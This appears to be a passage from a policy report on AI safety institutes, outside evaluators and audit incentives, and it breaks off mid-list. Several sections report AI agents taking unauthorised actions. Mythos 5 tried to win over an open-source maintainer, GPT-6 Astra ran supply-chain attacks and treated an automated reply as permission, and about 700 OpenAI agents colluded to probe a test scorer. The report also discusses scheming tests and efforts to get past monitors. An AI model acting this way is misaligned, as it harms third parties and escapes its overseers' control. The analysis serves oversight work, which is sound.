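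In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its staff were scientists, not politicians, and would not decide what counts as bias. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the change left a whole range of harms unaddressed. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* described the new name mainly as an attempt to please President Trump, but argued that the narrower focus would help the institute concentrate on catastrophic risks.

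The change was less drastic than the name suggests. Publications listed on AISI's website since then include studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and how persuasive chatbots are, though no title mentions bias. But Kyle used a speech to change which questions the testers would ask, which shows how much control a minister can have without altering any findings.

Companies give AISI access voluntarily. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* says the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. When an opposition leader raised this in Parliament, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about AI's risks in general. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that by October AISI was again getting major American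 models before release. Kyle said in 2025 that the government would make the voluntary agreements mandatory, but it has not done so.

### The American center

The US institute sits in the Commerce Department, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was to be the industry's main point of contact in government. When CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from across government could take part and comment through a task force on AI and national security.

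So the center had good access to models but little influence on decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with the center only peripherally involved. The center's director reportedly received a briefing on what the Anthropic model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. The outcome depended more on a contest for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. This account relies partly on unnamed sources, but nobody in the government or the companies had a legal duty to listen to the center.

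Being part of a standards agency did not protect the American center either. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing assessments of models. In July AISI still published a joint assessment with the center, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. That finding was welcome in Washington, but a single example cannot show that the administration was deciding which assessments to allow based on their findings.

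Burns's successor resigned after a few months. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump ordered agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

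| Late 2026 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Henry de Zoete, chief executive | an acting director, who also runs the parent institute |
| Annual budget | six to eight times the American figure, depending on the estimate | about $10 million |
| Access to models | voluntary | voluntary |
| Publication | frequent | model assessments stopped in June |
| Contact with the head of government | writes to the prime minister | informal reports to a White House office |

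Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials could change or suppress the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to Trump could bring it prominence and money. Both could be right. When the center was several layers below the president, his advisers could ignore its work and still remove its director.

### Three British warnings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI published its own tests six days later. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that would take a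 human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. A more serious limit, which AISI spelled out, was that the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests therefore showed a danger to small, weakly defended organisations. AISI advised organisations to update their software, control access and keep logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. Security experts cited the findings widely. The clearest consequence inside government was a better test, with harder networks that AISI built in consultation with the NCSC.

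The second warning came from an accident at AISI itself. In late July, agents in one of its cyber tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 instances across 122 attempts. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project so it could attack through the project's software. AISI knows of no resulting harm. It published an account of the incident and later changed its security.

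Its researchers then reproduced this kind of attack in a simulation and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to allow only the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. AISI cautioned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

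AISI published this on 28 September, several weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, had already described independent tests with similar results. But OpenAI's launch announcement left out those tests and reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought that Astra was much better behaved.

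It is hard to trace any ministerial decision to this finding. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to look at how companies and others might report serious AI incidents. He warned that Britain could suffer something like a recent breach of Australian health data, which the Australian prime minister had attributed to an OpenAI agent. That breach may have influenced him more than the simulated one in Britain. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the minister's plans contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers.

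The third warning reached the prime minister directly. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. That result makes a true success rate below about 78 percent unlikely. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

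Again the safeguards were off, and no human defenders were watching. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI published these results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model went on sale with safeguards. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to reassess their defences and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. He stressed that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

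TRT Haber, from Turkey's state broadcaster, reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* that Burnham had received the results before he appeared in front of a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He also had a letter from AISI's leaders about a broader danger, that AI might soon build its successors with little human involvement. As evidence they cited company figures, including one that each OpenAI researcher now directs AI work equal to almost six eight-hour days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. According to Inc. Russia's detailed account of the letter, they acknowledged relying heavily on developers' internal measurements and said that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress.

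Burnham read out the conclusion of AISI's letter that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and he kept its qualifier, "though remain highly uncertain". Blair had not taken the same care over Iraq. But Burnham's description of a "dangerous tipping point" sounded more certain than the letter. He asked AISI to publish the letter, so the public could compare it with what he said. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an agreement on human control of AI while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists no new legal power over AI developers.

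This is the best example so far of a safety institute getting a prime minister to heed a warning, though other events may have helped. A cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, had disrupted the welfare ministry the week before, and Burnham had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Jervis would say that the letter arrived when the prime minister already cared about the problem but had not yet settled on a policy.

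### The scheming tests and David Sacks

Burnham used AISI's work roughly as its staff intended. In 2025 an American official had used it in nearly the opposite way.

That July, AISI researchers criticised studies of "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues aims that its developers do not want. They argued that many of the studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and invited exaggerated readings. A control condition for a blackmail test might check whether a model blackmails someone to avoid being replaced or is simply following cues in its instructions. The researchers compared the field to 1970s research in which excited scientists misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

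David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, claimed the paper showed that such tests used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". He had a point about some of the tests. A researcher behind Anthropic's blackmail study told Transformer that his team had kept closing off a model's other options until the harmful one looked best.

But the AISI researchers had said they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously. They had also praised one well-known study for its strong control condition and acknowledged that their criticisms did not apply to every paper. Sacks used their case for better research as a reason to ignore the danger. Nobody had altered the paper, and he had no authority over the researchers. Criticism from a foreign safety institute was probably more useful to him than the same words from his own staff because, as Rovner argues, leaders value assessors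 who look independent.

AISI could not have prevented this without keeping quiet about weak research. Its Astra study a year later was better protected because it compared three models under the same conditions and checked whether clearer instructions changed the result. By then Sacks himself had backed Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's warnings and the idea of a slowdown, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

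### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces his post. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. They are to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead, protect Americans' interests and deal with AI companies and other groups.

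Clayton has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter also calls for a review of how the government learns about breaches and other incidents, and for ways to strengthen its response under existing law. This could give the president one senior official responsible for AI warnings, as Easterly urged in August. The center in the Commerce Department never had such an official near the president.

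Clayton's two jobs conflict. As director of national intelligence, he heads agencies whose standards forbid shaping an assessment to serve a policy. As head of the force, he is supposed to recommend policy and keep the United States ahead. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and told CNBC that a pause would be a bad strategy. Kent feared that analysts who advised on policy would become advocates, and Clayton had taken a position before his review of the risks was finished.

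The force's announced members include nobody from the Commerce Department or its testing center. The White House office to which the center's staff now report may pass their findings to the force, but the former officials did not say so. Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers, whom Sacks co-chairs. The president will hear from several groups, but the ones with the best access to him are led by people who have publicly argued about how fast AI should advance, while the testing center has no permanent director. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, expects that treating model safety as a national security matter will mean more secrecy. If so, Congress will find it harder to notice when the testers and the president's advisers disagree.

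### The EU's qualified alert

The European Union's AI Act gives some warners a formal right to start an inquiry. The European Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not have ties to AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Companies, ministers and members of the public cannot issue these alerts.

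The panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category that brings extra duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. The alert must give reasons, identify the developer's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and include anything else the panel considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

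The Commission informs a board of representatives from the member states and may then use its powers to investigate. It can demand documents, test the model directly or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

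The EU panel can issue an alert without being asked, which gives it some independence from politicians' timing, whereas Burnham chose when the public would read AISI's letter. The Commission can still do nothing, but it would have a reasoned document on file that might embarrass it later. The panel also has less direct contact with the models than AISI does, because it must ask the Commission to request information from developers.

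No qualified alert seems to have become public so far. That is weak evidence about whether the procedure works, because the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models took effect only in August 2026 and the Act does not oblige the panel to announce an alert.

### Independent by law or inside government

British politicians disagree about whether AISI should get legal powers. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of banning superintelligence argues that AISI has the expertise to enforce a ban. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single independent body, set up by law, that could punish companies (ITPro, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In November the House of Commons business committee proposed instead that AISI supply the evidence, ministers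 decide which risks society should accept, and a new regulator have the power to pause training or block a release (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

There are good reasons to keep the testers inside government. They can work with the NCSC and the intelligence agencies, and they can reach a prime minister before he speaks. Companies may share more with testers who cannot punish them. Developers have given testers versions of their models that lack safeguards, and AISI's staff say companies fix the faults AISI finds. An institute that could block a release over those faults would probably see fewer of them, unless the law compelled companies to cooperate.

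The argument for a law is that these arrangements are easy to change. A company can withhold a model, a minister can rewrite the testers' agenda, and a president can remove a director within days and stop publication. AISI has survived under three prime ministers from two parties, but none is known to have been hostile to its findings. The American center stopped publishing within about a year and a half of a change of president.

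However, a law could protect testers while leaving them in a government building beside the officials they brief. It could give them a right of access to models, a duty to publish and a director who serves a fixed term. These protections would have to be specific. Congress already required objective intelligence when Gabbard dismissed Collins, but that requirement did not limit her power to do so. A general promise of independence for AISI would be just as easy to get around.

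The business committee's plan comes closest to combining the advantages. Ministers would still decide what risk is acceptable and answer for that decision, and the testers would not have to defend enforcement decisions of their own. But the new regulator would depend on AISI's evidence, and AISI still needs the companies' consent to access their models. The committee listed this lack of legal powers among ten critical gaps. According to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill that concern statutory powers for AISI. The government has so far rejected a single regulator.

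## Outside evaluators and the companies that let them in

Private evaluators share AISI's weakness of needing an AI company's consent to test its models. Until 2026 they mostly worked from outside, querying a model over the internet shortly before its release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, did some early work of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR later asked people not to say that it had audited those models.

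An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for this arrangement. Charnock and Williams's team want evaluators to know nearly as much as the company's own safety staff while keeping editorial control, the power to decide what goes into the published report. Kent similarly wanted intelligence analysts to learn officials' plans without working for them.

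### The case for going inside

Charnock and colleagues argue that many dangers now arise before a company releases anything. Developers use their best models to write code, run experiments and train other models, and the risk depends on what those models can access and how well staff watch them. Someone who tests the finished model from outside cannot see any of this. A copy of the company's internal systems built for outsiders would soon be out of date, because engineers change the real ones so often. An evaluator in the building can question the engineer who wrote the code, compare the written procedure with what people actually do, and follow up a surprise the same day. A leak is also less likely if evaluators use the company's laptops in its offices than if the company opens sensitive systems to the internet.

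Other industries already have outside inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, American slaughterhouses need a federal inspector present, and bank examiners are permanently based at the largest banks. But the law gives those inspectors access, while AI evaluators need the company's permission, which it can withdraw.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do comparable work and requiring the company to explain any refusal. Companies worry that visitors will overhear trade secrets or that a court will demand their records. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Evaluators worry that staff will watch their words or move difficult conversations to channels that visitors cannot read.

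A visit of fixed length is easy to plan but may end before the evaluators understand the systems they are assessing. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence because internal systems change quickly. Kent's fear applies here too, since evaluators who share an office with developers for a year may come to share their outlook. The paper's remedies are to rotate evaluators, to make them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed, and to have colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Rotation may be the hardest to sustain, because few people are qualified and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems.

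If visits are only occasional, a company that decides when they happen may invite evaluators when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would prevent this, but evaluators need security checks, laptops and supervision, which are hard to arrange without notice. Until a permanent presence is possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest regular visits and extra ones after serious incidents.

They also want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could correct errors and remove sensitive details, but it could not remove a finding for being unfavourable, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions. They discuss another option, an exit clause that would let a company block publication. More companies might then take part, but those with the most to hide could keep the findings from the public.

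Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. That is plausible, but when they wrote, the only direct evidence was two short visits.

### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious ones. METR described at least one of the weaknesses as far from obvious to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far that evaluators find more from inside. The case was favourable, though, because a member of Anthropic's staff started the collaboration (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026), and a company that asks testers to look for weaknesses probably intends to fix them.

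The visit to OpenAI followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. About 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test had found a way to communicate and joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

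The extra days greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the shared message board. The investigators traced a random sample of messages and estimated that they now had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from the smaller set that OpenAI had selected.

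OpenAI still shaped the inquiry by setting the dates that the investigators could examine and agreeing seven questions with them, one of which it had asked for. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's plans to fix them. The investigators could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also been running Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that their own agents had misled them.

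The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credit. The credit was a small risk to their independence, since they spent it on the investigation itself, but their need to be invited back was a bigger one.

### The fear of deterring developers

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they were "consciously aware" they might discourage AI developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents. They say this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their conclusions.

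The footnote is unusually direct evidence of self-censorship. Pillar conceded that self-censorship is generally hard to prove, and the inquiries into Iraq had to ask analysts whether anyone had pressured them. Here the warners volunteered the admission even though it makes their own report less persuasive, so readers have good reason to believe it.

It is harder to tell how much they held back. The published report includes details that reflect badly on OpenAI, such as the number of attacking agents and the finding that agents knew their actions were unethical. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post that one of the investigators published on Planned Obsolescence that week, is more alarmed and calls the incident "a major warning shot". People write more freely in a personal post than in a joint report, so the difference in tone may have nothing to do with OpenAI.

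METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a section on AI research and development did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. The review shows that METR does not soften all its criticism of companies that give it access. But METR was criticising reasoning that Anthropic had already written down, and revealing something that only an insider could know might be riskier for METR.

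The Frontier Risk Report contains a similar admission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR private information and access to their most capable internal models. In return, they could withdraw unannounced and redact private information. Partly because it needed good working relationships, METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

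An evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend, but readers cannot check whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. Leaving out comparisons between companies is a clearer loss, because a minister or a customer would want to know which company's safeguards are weakest.

Together, these statements are strong evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators emphasise and how hard they resist redactions, but much weaker evidence that it changes the main findings, since the only people who can compare what METR thought with what it published say that it did not. An independent reader who promised secrecy could test this by comparing the private and public versions of a report. For example, the private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, to protect its intellectual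 property. The reader could judge whether the missing excerpts would have changed the impression the report gives.

### From pledges to contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access. At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which made independent evaluation one of four safety measures. Trump called it "morally binding", but its signatories did not specify how to carry out the evaluations.

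Evaluators published their own conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The companies then had to write contracts. Reuters reported that on 5 October both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking to approve whole reports. Reuters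 had also seen an existing contract that let a company forbid evaluators from publishing confidential information.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers employee-level access. METR can publish its assessments without approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how it builds its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly describe what Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are close to what Amodei promised, and much better than METR's early confidentiality agreements.

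OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, sets out their terms. The table compares them with the earlier arrangements.

| Evaluator and host | People and length | Scope | Control of publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | one person, three weeks | some of the monitoring of internal agents | sensitive information redacted | no fee |
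| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | three people, six days | seven questions about the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI could redact any private information beyond the basic scope and terms | no fee, about $400,000 of computing credit |
| Faculty at Anthropic, announced in September | not settled when announced | not settled when announced | not settled when announced | Anthropic pays |
| METR at Anthropic, October | six people, ongoing under Amodei's pledge | risks, incidents and safety practices | no approval needed, narrow redactions | METR takes no fee |
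| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | six people, four months | whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | not known |
| METR at OpenAI, November | not known | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | not known | METR takes no fee |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | no public results on models used only inside OpenAI | not known |
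| Goodfire at OpenAI, November | not known | models' internal workings during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some lessons public | not known |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Alignment tests check whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

The companies are understandably cautious because they fear that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from serving two companies at once. But some trade secrets are relevant to risk. How a company trains a model, for example, may explain why the model misbehaves, so neither side can settle such cases with a general rule.

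A reasonable safeguard in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI can still weaken its evaluation. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may tell its readers so. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but it also limits the use of conversations with staff, which are one of the main benefits of working inside the company. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a claim, the company may work out who made it. Employees may have been especially wary because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over information they shared with outsiders.

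Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but does not think they fulfil Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging system, they can talk only to certain people, and none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. Nathan Calvin, another critic, calls METR's part extremely narrow, though he thinks the collaborations are a reasonable first step. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which is worded much more loosely than Altman's pledge.

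Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that even METR's team at Anthropic is big enough. He predicts in Global Security Mag that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but Krell notes that banks get large teams with decades of established practice. Small teams can still be useful, as the two resident inspectors at some nuclear plants are, but those inspectors can call on a regulator with legal powers.

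Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator, and METR is the only one at the top. Evaluators in the middle can publish without approval but see less than METR does. Those at the bottom, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic argues that new evaluators first have to learn how its models work and build a relationship with it. But an evaluator who hopes to move up has a reason not to annoy the company that decides on promotions. METR may have won better terms because its reputation makes its approval valuable and its departure embarrassing, while an unknown firm has little to bargain with.

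### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Faculty, a British AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The open letter opposed this kind of commercial tie. Faculty's chief executive says that independence is critical, and he may mean it, but Faculty has more to lose from a harsh report than METR does.

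The best causal evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test another system on 473 plants. They randomly put about half the plants under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules changed several things at once:

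- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they visited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement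 did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The trial changed more than the source of payment, and random assignment or the repeat measurements may explain much of its effect. A technician can also establish the correct pollution reading within days, whereas two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers. METR probably has stronger professional reasons for honesty than a firm that competes on price to measure smoke, so the gap between 7 and 59 percent is a poor guide to how much AI evaluators distort their findings.

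The reasoning behind the trial does carry over. Suppose an evaluator values its future work with a company at V, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by p. The expected cost of candour is then p × V. If a contract is worth $2 million and a harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the risk of losing it, the expected cost is $600,000. Refusing payment, as METR does, reduces V but not to zero, because METR also needs access to do its research. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and computing credit. Random assignment instead reduces p, because the company no longer decides which evaluators return.

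METR has therefore adopted only part of the Gujarat reform. Companies pay it no fee, but they still choose whether to invite it. Both of METR's admissions concern the invitation, which suggests that removing fees alone would leave much of the pressure in place.

### Pooled funding

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examine how to separate funders from evaluators without making taxpayers pay. They think developers currently control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. They also warn that embedding evaluators on the companies' terms could make narrow, developer-centred evaluation seem normal. Some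 of them work for Humane Intelligence, Chowdhury's evaluation company, which might gain from a fund that supports more evaluators.

A company might, for example, pay into the fund according to how much computing power it uses for training, so it would owe the same amount whichever evaluator came and whatever the evaluator wrote. The fund could also pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat. This would work best for questions that a second team can check directly, such as whether a monitoring system catches a planted violation. It would work less well for a general judgment about risk, though the second team could still say whether it would have reached the same judgment.

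Assigning evaluators would be harder than it was in Gujarat. Many firms can measure smoke, but few organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, and one of them may be much better than the others at studying a model's internal workings. The body that runs the fund could choose at random among the evaluators qualified for each task. Regular reassignment would also limit the attachments that form during a long stay, but evaluators would lose knowledge of a company's systems each time they moved, and companies would have to show their secrets to more people.

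The body itself could come under pressure. If the government appointed its leaders, a president might replace them as quickly as the White House removed the American testing center's director. If the companies appointed them, developers would collectively have the control that each now has alone. Fixed terms and a mixed board would help. The fund would also need a law requiring companies to admit the evaluators it sent, because otherwise a company could pay its share and still refuse to let them in.

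### The new audit laws

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. Under SB 315, which it adopted in July 2026, large developers of the most advanced models must "annually retain a third party" to check that they comply with the law's safety requirements, starting in 2028. These companies will no longer be able to avoid audits by not inviting auditors. But "retain" suggests that the developer will hire its own auditor and presumably pay the fee, which is the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The public will also learn only as much from the audits as the law requires, since a company can comply with its own published safety plan even if the plan is weak.

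California has started by setting rules for auditors. Under SB 813, which it passed in September 2026, organisations can ask the state's Government Operations Agency to recognise them as independent verification organisations by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. They need this recognition by 2028. A companion measure, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 does not require developers to use any evaluator, recognised or not. Recognition may help a good evaluator bargain with companies, but it gives a reluctant company no reason to let one in.

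A stronger law would combine Illinois's requirement that developers undergo audits with California's vetting of auditors by an agency, since each state lacks what the other has. It would also need the Gujarat rules for choosing and paying auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require both audits and vetting. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess large developers every six months. That department also houses the testing center that the White House has stopped from publishing, so the licensing process would need its own protection.

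Illinois has until 2028 to decide how developers and auditors are matched. It could keep the annual audit requirement and let a state agency draw each developer's auditor from a list of qualified firms.

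## Safety teams inside AI companies and their executives

Until laws compel outside audits, a company's own safety staff are the warners with the best view of a new model. They test it long before most outside evaluators arrive, and they can question the engineers who built it. They are close to the decision-maker in all five senses of distance: they work in the same company, know its plans, depend on its executives for pay and promotion, need permission to publish, and recommend action as well as report findings.

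### From a test result to a launch decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a warning about a model's dangerous abilities goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on any model that might have reached a dangerous level of ability, and write a report.
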